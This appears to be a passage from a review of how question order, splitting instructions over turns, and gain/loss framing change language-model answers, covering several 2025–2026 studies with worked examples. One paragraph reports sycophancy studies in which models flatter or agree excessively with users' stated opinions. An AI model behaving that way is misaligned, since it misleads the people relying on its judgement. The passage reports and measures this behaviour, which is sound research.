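A much simpler process can satisfy the equality too. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, considers respondents who, on the second question, repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer as if the question had come first. If the first-place yes rates are u for A and v for B, then in either order

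p(answers disagree) = (1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Swapping u and v changes nothing, so q is always zero.

The published rates are 0.50 for Clinton and 0.68 for Gore when each is asked about first. With a repetition rate of 0.3, the two answers disagree with probability 0.7 × (0.16 + 0.34) = 0.35 in both orders. Asking about Gore second lowers his rate from 0.68 to 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.68 = 0.626, and asking about Clinton second raises his from 0.50 to 0.554. Without any quantum mathematics, repetition thus satisfies the QQ equality and moves both ratings in the direction that Gallup observed.

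This simple model fits the poll's details less well. Matching the observed disagreement of about 0.22 requires a repetition rate of about 0.54. At that rate, among people who answered yes or no, Clinton's rating should rise from 53% to 66% and Gore's should fall from 76% to 64%, but the actual second-place figures were 59% and 67%. The model also always moves the two ratings toward each other by equal amounts, so it can't produce the other three patterns in Moore's list. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues had rejected a repetition model of this type because it makes order effects proportional to the difference between the first-place rates, whereas the correlation between order effects and that difference was only 0.04 in the human data.

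*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* reports that a wider class of classical models, in which people sometimes repeat their choice, yields the equality and fits the human data about as well as the quantum model. It also reports that treating all survey respondents as alike can lead researchers to wrongly reject some of these models. So although the QQ equality is a real regularity in human answers, it is weak evidence for the quantum account in particular.

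Repetition can also break the equality. If respondents repeat a yes 50% of the time but a no only 10% of the time, and the first-place rates are again 0.50 and 0.68, the answers disagree with probability 0.386 in one order and 0.314 in the other. A language model that is more likely to repeat a yes than a no would show this kind of imbalance.

### Kang's audit of a language model

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, and three were historical pairs with the names changed, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore. The other five were new, including one on whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

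For each pair, Kang put question A to the model in a user message and read the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Kang then split the conversation into two branches, each with a different answer written into the history as the model's own turn, asked question B in both, and read the probabilities again. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer in its branch gives the probabilities of all four combinations. Kang then repeated the procedure with B first. Asking the two questions in separate conversations and multiplying the results would have missed any influence of one answer on the other.

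For the 13 pairs with historical or substituted names and wording, the model had to answer A or B, and each message listed what the letters meant. Kang counterbalanced the letters by running each of these pairs with both assignments of letters to answers and averaging the results. For the five new pairs, the model answered Yes or No.

The equality held to within 0.02 in five of the 18 pairs. But the model's answers were saturated in 17 of the 18, meaning that one answer had a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points where Kang read the probabilities. Kang then reran the eight pairs with a known year, telling the model to answer as an average American survey respondent in that year (1997, for example). Seven of the eight were still saturated.

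Saturation changes what the equality is testing. A group of people can split 50–50 on Clinton because its members disagree, but a saturated model gives the same answer nearly every time. Under one labelling, the probability that its two answers disagree is therefore usually close to 0 or 1 in each order. This puts q near 1 or −1 if one answer flips when the order changes, and near 0 if neither or both flip. One historical pair went from q = −0.01 under direct questioning to −1.00 with the survey instruction, because the two answers then always agreed in one order and always disagreed in the other.

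The assignment of letters had a large effect. For the 1997 Clinton and Gore pair, q was −0.56 under one assignment and +0.92 under the other, so the average of +0.18 represents neither result. In eight of the 13 pairs, switching the letters changed q or the total order sensitivity (the sum of the sizes of the two order effects) by more than 0.3. In four pairs, it changed the conclusion about whether the equality held. A study that used only one assignment would have reported some of these results as facts about the model's judgements.

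Kang compared q with this total to test whether the imbalance went beyond what the order effects could explain. Suppose one question's yes rate moves by 7 points between orders and the other's by 8. Then at least 7% of the answers to one question and 8% of the answers to the other must change. Each changed answer can create or remove at most one disagreement, so these minimum changes can move the disagreement rate by at most 15 points. A larger imbalance would mean that the answers changed more than the yes rates require. In a theory called Contextuality-by-Default, "contextuality" refers only to this excess.

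No pair showed a clear excess, though two remained undecided under direct questioning and three with the survey instruction. In several pairs, q was almost exactly as large as the total order sensitivity, as would happen if only one of the two answers flipped. In one historical pair, the equality held almost perfectly even though asking a question second instead of first lowered the yes rate for A by 39 points and raised it for B by 39 points. With A first, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 0.387 and no to both the rest of the time. With B first, it always answered no to both. The equality held trivially because the two answers never disagreed in either order.

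The saturation doesn't seem to be a measurement fault. The permitted answers took up almost all the probability. For selected question pairs, Kang also drew 200 complete pairs of answers in each order, and their frequencies matched the calculated probabilities. Later software tests showed that generating many replies in one batch could distort them, so Kang reran these checks one reply at a time and reached the same conclusions. More sampling would only have estimated the same lopsided probabilities more precisely.

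These results don't show whether the model is quantum-like, because repetition, projection and fixed answers can all satisfy the equality, and the 13 failures need not have a common cause. The probabilities also can't stand in for the spread of opinion in a population. But Kang tested one small model that answered in one word or letter, and doesn't claim that other models or formats would saturate in the same way. The cause of the saturation is unknown. Training a model to follow instructions may make it more decisive, the answer letters may bias its responses, or the model may have strong leanings on these questions.

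Saturated probabilities can still carry some information about an earlier answer's influence. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of 2.3 in log-odds, so Armstrong's coupling κ could detect the effect even though it would change fewer than one reply in a hundred. Researchers can learn more from the log-odds about whether the earlier answer had any influence, but they need the probabilities to know what users will see.

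### Order in questionnaires given to models

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of survey respondents, often by giving the model many personas with different ages, incomes or political views. Differences between personas may restore some of the spread that a single saturated model lacks. Kang points out that averaging over personas can hide violations of the equality. If half the personas have q = +0.4 and the other half −0.4, the average is 0, which satisfies the equality although no persona does. Studies therefore need to report the separate results alongside the average.

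The same problem affects simpler comparisons. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) gave models a survey experiment on affordable housing that included questions, in random order, about homes near to and far from the respondent. Order shifted one estimate of how much proximity mattered by 0.367 for both Qwen and Llama, 0.163 for Mistral and 0.100 for Gemma 3, and all four shifts were statistically significant. Averaged over both orders, Qwen's estimate was equivalent to the human one, so a reader who saw only the average would have taken the model for a good substitute for human respondents.

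The human shift in that study was 0.036 and not significant. The study didn't directly test the difference between models and people, and the human confidence interval was wide enough to include shifts as large as those of Gemma 3 and Mistral. The result therefore doesn't establish that models are more sensitive to order than people.

According to Kang's summary of earlier work, *CAPE* (Sandhan and colleagues, 2025) gave models personality tests with the preceding conversation left in place and found that sensitivity to question order depended on the model. Armstrong adds that order effects can differ between releases of a model and between system prompts, and recommends testing for them before relying on simulated answers. Researchers may therefore learn little about the answers their study will collect if they test last year's release or leave out the study's persona instructions.

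The order of the answer options also affects responses. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale in half its runs with a small model, Phi-3-mini, and the mean answer moved by an average of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was not systematically different when the researchers replaced persona instructions with versions of the model trained to express particular groups' opinions, which suggests that it came from the underlying model. Kang also cites Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), who ran 334,800 simulated interviews with 18 models and found that almost all of them had a recency bias, which is usually modest in humans.

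Researchers may accept question-order effects to save money. Sending each question separately for every simulated person means paying for the same background text each time, so some studies put several questions in one request. *SCBO* (2026) notes that each predicted answer then depends on which questions accompany it and in what order. Its method tries to use this dependence, since a correct early answer can serve as evidence for later ones, though a wrong one could mislead the model. A helpful order may be worth having when the aim is to predict what a particular person would say. But when researchers want to measure how opinions on two topics are related, asking the questions together may create part of the relation they report. Asking a sample of the same questions in fresh conversations would show how much of it the batching created.

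## Giving information all at once or over several turns

People who use chat assistants often spread one request over many messages. For example, a user might want to know how long a boy called Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user first asks how long Jay will take, then gives the rate, then the target, and mentions the melting last, a model that answers after the third message will say three hours, which is correct for the facts given so far.

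If the model's answer is still "three hours" after the last message, the cause could be the order of the facts, the number of messages, or an early answer given before the model had all the facts. Each possibility needs its own comparison. A researcher can test order by putting everything in one message and shuffling the facts. They can test the number of turns by keeping the order fixed, sending one fact per message and saving the question for the end, so that the model has nothing to answer before then. They can test the effect of an early answer by scripting the assistant's earlier turns, with "three hours" after the third message in one version and "Noted" in the other.

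Experiments often change several of these factors at once. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the observations in their medical cases, they also changed which facts the model had when it chose to answer.

### Primacy and recency in human judgement

Recency, which pollsters find with answer options, can also affect how people judge evidence. The opposite is primacy, in which earlier information has more influence than later information. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes the existence of such effects in people as largely established, but notes that studies disagree about the direction. In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a belief-adjustment model that tries to predict when each will occur. A person has a current belief S between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each piece of evidence:

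S(new) = S(old) + w × (s − R)

Here, s is the strength of the evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). R is a reference point, equal to 0 when the person is judging whether the evidence supports or undermines a claim. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* classes this as an anchor-and-adjust model, in which the old belief is the anchor.

The weight w depends on the current belief. It is α × S(old) for unfavourable evidence and β × (1 − S(old)) for favourable evidence, where α and β measure how sensitive the person is to each kind. The model therefore predicts that the same objection will lower a strong belief more than a weak one. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to test this prediction on experts.

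Suppose α and β are both 1, the belief starts at 0.5, and the person hears one favourable item of strength 0.6 and one unfavourable item of strength −0.6. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the unfavourable item comes first, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The later item has the larger effect in both cases. With two favourable items of strengths 0.6 and 0.2, the belief ends at 0.84 in either order. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) states that the model predicts strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

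An ideal Bayesian reasoner would show no order effect in either case, as *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* points out. If the reasoner starts at even odds and sees one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by four and another that divides them by four, it ends at even odds in either order. People behave more like Hogarth and Einhorn's model, at least with mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect that grew as the conflicting items differed more in value, and that persisted after participants received training in the task.

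These predictions apply to people who state their belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy instead when people give only one judgement at the end of a short series of simple items. Asking for answers along the way can therefore reverse an order effect in people.

### The split-instruction experiment

Laban and Hayashi designed the experiment that most later work on this question has used. They took instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. The snowball problem became five: how long Jay needs, who the fight is with, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. The first piece always stated the goal, and the others had to make sense in any order. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand.

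A second model then played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever suited the conversation and rephrasing it slightly. Software checked every reply for an attempted answer and scored any it found. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, and the best answer counted. The model under test therefore got several chances when the information was split across turns, but only one when it all came in a single message. It was not told that more information was coming.

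The researchers compared five conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | Baseline |
| CONCAT | All the pieces as a list in one message | Shows whether splitting or rewording lost information |
| SHARDED | One piece per turn | Shows the effect of spreading the pieces over turns |
| RECAP | The same as SHARDED, then a message repeating every piece | Shows whether the model can recover at the end |
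| SNOWBALL | One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | Shows whether reminders along the way help |

The main experiment tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the first three conditions. The six tasks were writing short programs, database queries, software commands, table captions and document summaries, and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions, with ten runs per instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

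CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, while SHARDED scores were 39% lower than FULL scores on average. This is a relative fall, so a score of 80 would drop to about 49. Individual models lost between 34% and 50% on average, and Laban and Hayashi found that the strongest models lost about as much as the weaker ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

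The CONCAT result makes it unlikely that rewording caused the loss, but Laban and Hayashi had also selected instructions for that result. They kept an instruction only if a model scored at least 80% of its FULL score in two checks, one with the pieces listed in their usual order and one with the pieces after the first shuffled. The shuffled check tests the effect of order, since it keeps the same pieces in a single message. But they used it to discard instructions, so order within a message made little difference for those that remained. In SHARDED conversations, the simulated user chose the order, which could vary from run to run. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from order.

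The summary task showed one sign of an order effect. Documents arrived in batches, and the model wrote an updated summary with citations after each batch. After the eighth batch, 20% of citations were to documents from that batch, compared with 8% each for the second and third. Models cited the first and last batches most, which suggests both primacy and recency.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average score can't distinguish a model that always fails on some instructions from one that sometimes fails on all of them. Laban and Hayashi therefore calculated three numbers from the scores S₁ to S_N of repeated runs of the same instruction, each between 0 and 100:

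average performance P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They then averaged each number over the instructions. Suppose a model attempts ten instructions ten times each and succeeds in 60% of the attempts. If it always solves six of the instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last one, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

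When the instructions were split over several turns (SHARDED) instead of given in one message (FULL), aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The more capable models were also more reliable when given a single message, but all 15 models were about equally unreliable in split conversations. The researchers concluded that models keep most of their ability but lose consistency.

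This conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. In four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, so each run scores 100 or 0. A model that solves an instruction in either eight or two of ten runs then has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 on it. A fall from ten successes to eight raises unreliability from 0 to 100 and leaves aptitude unchanged. On these tasks, almost any moderate fall in success rates will look like a small loss of aptitude and a large loss of reliability, so the two numbers don't show that there were two separate problems.

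Lowering GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 1 to 0 more than halved its unreliability in FULL. In SHARDED, its unreliability stayed at about 50 when the simulated user's temperature was 1 and fell to around 30 only when both temperatures were 0, so variation in the user's messages probably caused some of the unreliability.

### Number of turns and early answers

To find out how many turns it takes to cause the loss, Laban and Hayashi took 31 instructions with eight pieces each and regrouped the pieces into versions with two to eight messages. With one message, GPT-4o had an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 19. With two messages, its aptitude was 87 and its unreliability was 49, and with eight they were 90 and 71. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 with one message to 45 with two and 56 with eight.

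The researchers conclude that splitting an instruction at all causes the problem, and that the number of pieces matters little. That fits the aptitude figures better than the unreliability figures, which kept rising for GPT-4o. They also note that these instructions were more complex than average, as most others had only three to five pieces, so splitting a simpler request across two messages may do less harm.

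Splitting an instruction across two messages adds a turn and also lets the model answer before it has the whole instruction. A small translation experiment comes closer to separating these changes. The simulated user sent a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and at each turn the model had to translate everything received so far. Later sentences rarely change how to translate earlier ones, so the model was missing little that it needed at any point. Neither model scored lower over five turns than with the whole document at once. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o's score rose from 35.9 to 40.9 and GPT-4o-mini's from 41.7 to 42.1. BLEU can miss inconsistencies between sentences, but the result suggests that extra turns alone don't cause a large loss.

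Early answers look more important. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. Models might wait longer on problems they would solve anyway, so this comparison can't prove that answering early lowers the scores.

Even correct final programs were longer in split conversations, averaging 850 characters compared with 668 in FULL, where the model got all the information at once. The researchers think this is because models build on earlier attempts, including wrong guesses about details the user had not yet given, instead of starting again.

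### When the user changes their mind

Real users also suggest changes and then accept or drop them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the split instructions to study this with eight mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. In one task, a chef buys four bags of onions that weigh 50 pounds each and cost $1.50 a pound, so the answer is $300. The researchers made four versions of the conversation, which differ in what happens after the user mentions the four bags:

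- **Original:** the user goes on to the weight and the price.
- **Neutral:** the user first asks two questions about how the number of bags enters the calculation.
- **Retained:** the user suggests two bags and then rejects the idea, so the answer is still $300.
- **Revised:** the user suggests two bags and then accepts the idea, so the answer becomes $150.

The researchers also put the original task and both kinds of decision into single messages. They scored only the final reply, so a lucky early guess did not count.

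| Version | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.73% | 55.43% |
| Neutral | not tested | 51.00% |
| Retained (change rejected) | 84.21% | 47.37% |
| Revised (change accepted) | 85.11% | 49.88% |

Spreading the original task over several turns lowered the score by 36.30 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to gradual disclosure. The neutral questions lowered it by another 4.43 points, which they call conversational overhead. The total drop from a single message to the Neutral conversation was 40.73 points.

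Compared with the Original conversation, accuracy was 8.06 points lower after a rejected change and 5.55 points lower after an accepted one. Those conversations are also two messages longer, so Neutral is the fairer comparison. Compared with Neutral, accuracy was 3.63 points lower after a rejected change and 1.12 points lower after an accepted one. The researchers appear to have run each conversation only once per model, so the 1.12-point difference could easily be chance.

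A change of mind can lower scores even within a single message. Adding a proposal and then rejecting it lowered scores by 7.52 points. Adding one and accepting it lowered them by 5.74 points compared with stating the revised task directly, on which the models scored 90.85%. So the revised tasks were not much harder in themselves, and the models had trouble working out which version applied.

Some of the errors may come from reusing information the user had rejected or replaced. Across ten models, 748 cases were right in Original but wrong in Retained, and in 59.63% of these the reply contained the rejected proposal. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna used a pay rate the user had just rejected and answered $8 instead of $6. The percentage also counts mentions in explanations and code comments, so a reply could mention the proposal without using it. After an accepted change, 30.97% of the new errors contained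 the old requirement.

Accuracy fell further with more discussion. In four of the models, it dropped by an average of 8.13 points after four rounds of neutral questions, and by 20.77 points after four proposals were made and rejected.

The effect varied widely between tasks. Averaging the published scores by task shows that spreading the original task over several turns lowered scores by about 53 points for database queries, 49 for software commands, 29 for arithmetic and 12 for programming. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4 Flash kept at least 85% accuracy in all four multi-turn versions of the programming tasks. But the proposed changes to these tasks only renamed a function, so this result doesn't show that the models can rework a program's logic when the user changes their mind. Even renaming was hard for some models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99% in the Original conversation but 44% when a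 new name was proposed and accepted.

Programming also accounts for about two thirds of the conversational overhead. Neutral questions lowered accuracy on programming tasks by 12 points on average, and by 30 points for Claude Sonnet 5, while average accuracy on database queries did not change. Perhaps asking about a function's name led models to choose a different name, which counts as a failure even if the program works. If so, the 4.43 points reflect this scoring rule more than a general loss of accuracy in longer conversations.

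The database scores are also odd because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% in the Original conversation, although they differ greatly in size. Some instructions may have lost a detail when the researchers split them, or the scoring may have rejected the same kinds of answer from all five models. A CONCAT condition would help to check this, but the study compares the conversations only with the original wording in one message, so the 36.30 points may include some loss from rewording.

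### A fault of the model or missing information

One defence of the models is that no one could solve the snowball problem before learning that the snowballs melt. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reran FULL and SHARDED conversations five times per task and also found a large gap between them. It attributes the gap to a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them. When a mediator rewrote the conversation as explicit, self-contained instructions, both performance and reliability improved. The study concludes that multi-turn conversation does not inherently produce highly variable results.

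This defence works better for the first answer than for the last. By the end of a SHARDED conversation, the model has received every piece, and a competent assistant should replace "three hours" with "five hours". Laban and Hayashi tested this on two models and four tasks with the RECAP condition, in which the final message repeats all the pieces. GPT-4o scored 90.9 in CONCAT, 59.1 in SHARDED and 76.6 in RECAP, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4, 50.4 and 66.5.

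In RECAP, the final message listed every piece of information and said that the model's earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list with no conversation before it, even though RECAP gave it more attempts. Missing information can't explain this gap, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. SNOWBALL's last message also contained every piece, but SNOWBALL helped GPT-4o less, with a score of 65.3, possibly because it didn't say that the earlier answers were wrong.

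Training results also suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models to respond to the full conversation as a frozen copy of the same model would respond to the complete instruction, which raised average accuracy from 40.31% to 51.12%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that a model's own single-message behaviour is enough to close most of the gap caused by incomplete instructions. If so, the models already had most of the ability they needed but failed to use it in conversation. When Laban and Hayashi instead warned models in the system instructions that information might arrive gradually, scores rose by only about 1%.

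All of these studies use Laban and Hayashi's tasks or adaptations of them, so they confirm the gap on such tasks but don't show how large it is elsewhere. The tasks are in English and have answers that a program can check. The users are simulated and occasionally make errors, and real users may split their requests less. In a study that Laban and Hayashi cite, people who had to get a model to carry out a known instruction gave all of it at once 34% of the time.

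RECAP shows that the earlier conversation does harm, but not whether the harm comes from the user's scattered messages or from the model's own replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) investigates this by keeping the user's messages from finished conversations and changing the assistant's side.

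## Reframing: when the same question is put in other words

A patient who asks a model about a treatment might write that it has a 60% chance of working, or that it has a 40% chance of not working. If the model recommends the treatment in the first case and hesitates in the second, the choice of words has changed the advice. This is reframing sensitivity, provided that the rewording was meant to leave the question the same. For a wording w and an alternative w′, a simple measure is

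Δ = p(yes | history, w′) − p(yes | history, w)

Averaging Δ over many items shows whether one wording shifts answers in a particular direction. Items that move in opposite directions cancel out, so researchers should also report how often the answer changes and compare that rate with the noise floor.

"The same question" is the difficult part of the definition, because two wordings can match in different ways. They can match in logic, so that one is true exactly when the other is. They can match in probabilities, giving every outcome the same chance. They can match only in the facts that come with them, as when two patients ask different questions about the same clinical trials. Or they can match in the information they convey, so that a listener learns the same thing from either. Many pairs match in one of these ways but not in another, and this affects whether a changed answer is a mistake.

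### The disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. Some people chose between two programmes in gain wording, and others chose between the same two programmes in loss wording:

| | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that no one is |
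| Loss wording | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that no one dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die, so the two certain options are the same, and so are the two risky ones. All four also save 200 people on average. Yet 72% of people chose the certain option in gain wording and only 22% in loss wording, according to Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*

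Kahneman and Tversky explain the result with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains but take them when choosing between losses. In 1986 they argued that such results violate description invariance, the principle that a rational person makes the same decision however the problem is described.

Imperatrice and colleagues gave the problem to Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. Jev chose the certain option in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 97% of the 500 runs with loss wording, but loss wording raised the average probability of the risky option by 34 points. In an adapted version of the problem, loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points, and Jev chose the certain option every time. A study that recorded only choices would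 have missed both shifts, and one that used only the famous version would have suggested that loss wording always raises the probability of the risky option.

### What a choice of words can reveal

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a changed answer is irrational only if the two wordings are information equivalent as well as logically equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant to the decision. When two research teams have the same record, people are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that is generally impressive and the failure rate of one that is not.

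Suppose a manager describes a good team by its successes 80% of the time and a weak team with the same record by its successes 40% of the time. A listener who initially thinks the team is equally likely to be good or weak should raise the probability that it is good to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 after hearing about its successes, and lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 after hearing about its failures. Giving the team more money after hearing about its successes is then a sensible response to evidence.

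The same dispute arises over why people rate ground beef more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast the common explanation, that "lean" has more pleasant associations, with the idea that "75% lean" implies the beef is leaner than usual. Fisher (2020) discusses this second idea as "reference point information" in *Meaning and framing*.

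In the reference entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie themselves leave open whether the objection applies to risky choices such as the disease problem, and how flexibly listeners use the information. Their evidence concerns descriptions of a single attribute, such as fat content. What listeners can infer from the wording also depends on how the speaker came to use it. A patient who copies "40% chance of failure" from a leaflet may reveal nothing about the treatment beyond the number.

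The size of the fall, from 72% to 22%, can't settle whether it comes from a hint in the wording, because even a weak hint can be enough to decide between two options that are almost equally good. A better test would be to tell the model that a coin toss determined the wording. The choice of words would then carry no information, and any remaining effect would be hard to defend as a reasonable inference.

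### Odds stated as success or failure

The wordings of the startup question from Zhang and colleagues are equivalent in logic and probability, since a 60% chance of a good outcome is a 40% chance of not getting one. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers selected and refined 60 in each of four areas: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each of these 240 scenarios appeared with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), for a total of 2,880 prompts. Two annotators checked that the paired wordings described the same decision.

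Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. The recommendation changed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%), but it switched between yes and no in only 42 (0.63%). From gain to loss wording, the answer went from uncertain to no in 1,301 groups and from yes to uncertain in 681. These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, so loss wording mostly made the models more reluctant to recommend the action.

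The explanations changed too. Three people who did not know which wording the model had received rated 140 pairs of replies from 1 to 5. They judged that replies to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23).

GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63.3% of groups. The other six models did so in 21.6% to 33.4% of groups, with an average of about 27%. The neutral wording is little help in identifying which frame causes the change because, like the gain wording, it states the chance of a positive outcome.

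In a follow-up with three models and 32 scenarios, prompts in a more conversational style gave nearly the same result as the original templates, with changes in 34.2% and 36.8% of comparisons, both far above the noise floor of 7.12%. When the researchers then restated the odds in a standard form, with the chance of success followed by the chance of failure, the rate of change fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

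We can learn little about the models from this fall, because the standard form turns both wordings into the same sentence. The rest of the prompt was already the same, so the researchers were in effect running one prompt repeatedly, and 6.7% is about what we would expect from the noise floor. The result does show that a developer can remove the inconsistency by rewriting the odds before the model receives them. But the standard sentence always puts success first, and the advice might differ if it put failure first.

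The researchers also kept the two wordings but instructed the models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities. The recommendation still changed in 22.8% of comparisons. If the models had only been inferring something reasonable from the user's choice of words, the instruction should have removed more of the effect.

Consistent advice can still be bad. Most of the scenarios leave out how much the user values each outcome, so they have no correct answer, and "uncertain" may often be the most sensible reply.

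### Questions, opinions and shifts of emphasis

"Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" and "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" contain the same claim, but the user states an opinion only in the second. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) reworded 40 debatable yes/no questions as statements, beliefs and convictions, for a total of 440 prompts. Two models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement.

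Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher. Part of this difference arises because a model has less opportunity to agree excessively with someone who has not stated an opinion. Comparing a question with another form therefore tests the effect of the user's opinion as well as wording, so a changed reply is not enough to show that the model is sensitive to reframing.

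*FramingQA* (2026) puts bias in the question, in a premise before a neutral question, or in both. It tests nine open-weight models on law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics, and finds that high accuracy on each version doesn't guarantee consistent answers between versions. For example, if a model gets 80% of questions right in each of two wordings but never misses the same question in both, 40% of its answers change between right and wrong.

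A paraphrase can also shift the emphasis while keeping the same topic and evidence. "How effective is this treatment?" and "How ineffective is this treatment?" ask about the same scale, but the second suggests that the treatment works poorly. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models such questions along with summaries of the relevant clinical trials. Another model classified each reply as saying that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or that the evidence was uncertain.

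Two replies to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for one reply to a positive question and one to a negative question. Framing therefore lowered agreement by about 4 percentage points, with the largest effect on questions about how effective or ineffective a treatment was. The researchers measured agreement between repeated replies only for positive questions. If replies to negative questions vary more, some of the 4-point difference is noise.

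Some of the paired questions change the facts as well as the wording. For example, one patient reports that a friend said the treatment "worked great", while the other reports that a friend said it "didn't work". A model that gives both reports a little weight may be responding to evidence, even if it is weak.

Answers to negative questions can also be ambiguous. If a model answers "no" to "Does this treatment not work?", the answer could mean that the treatment works or that it doesn't. Yun and colleagues avoid this by scoring the conclusion of the whole reply. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of tag questions in 106 models, raises a related problem with an earlier experiment that rephrased its questions in only one direction. If the answers shift toward "no", researchers can't tell whether the model tends to disagree or just favours the word "no". Rephrasing the questions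 in both directions lets them distinguish these two explanations.

### When models can read more before choosing

In most framing experiments, the researcher decides everything the model reads. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, let models choose some of it. Their four scenarios concerned a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a sure option that kept a third of what was at risk and a gamble that kept all or nothing. Before choosing, a model could open cards about costs, timing, the worst case and other details. There were seven cards, and the limit was 0, 2, 3 or 4.

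Each scenario appeared in both gain and loss wording. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose the certain option in gain wording:

| Model | 0 cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
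| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with two cards than with none in every model, but it grew again in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini as they read more cards. The researchers counted a gap as small only if its whole 95% interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard.

The cards may have reduced the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed models toward the certain option in the loss wording, while in the gain wording the models already chose it nearly every time. The cards also described outcomes in both gain and loss terms. The format changed too, because the model answered immediately without cards but first replied with its selection when there were cards.

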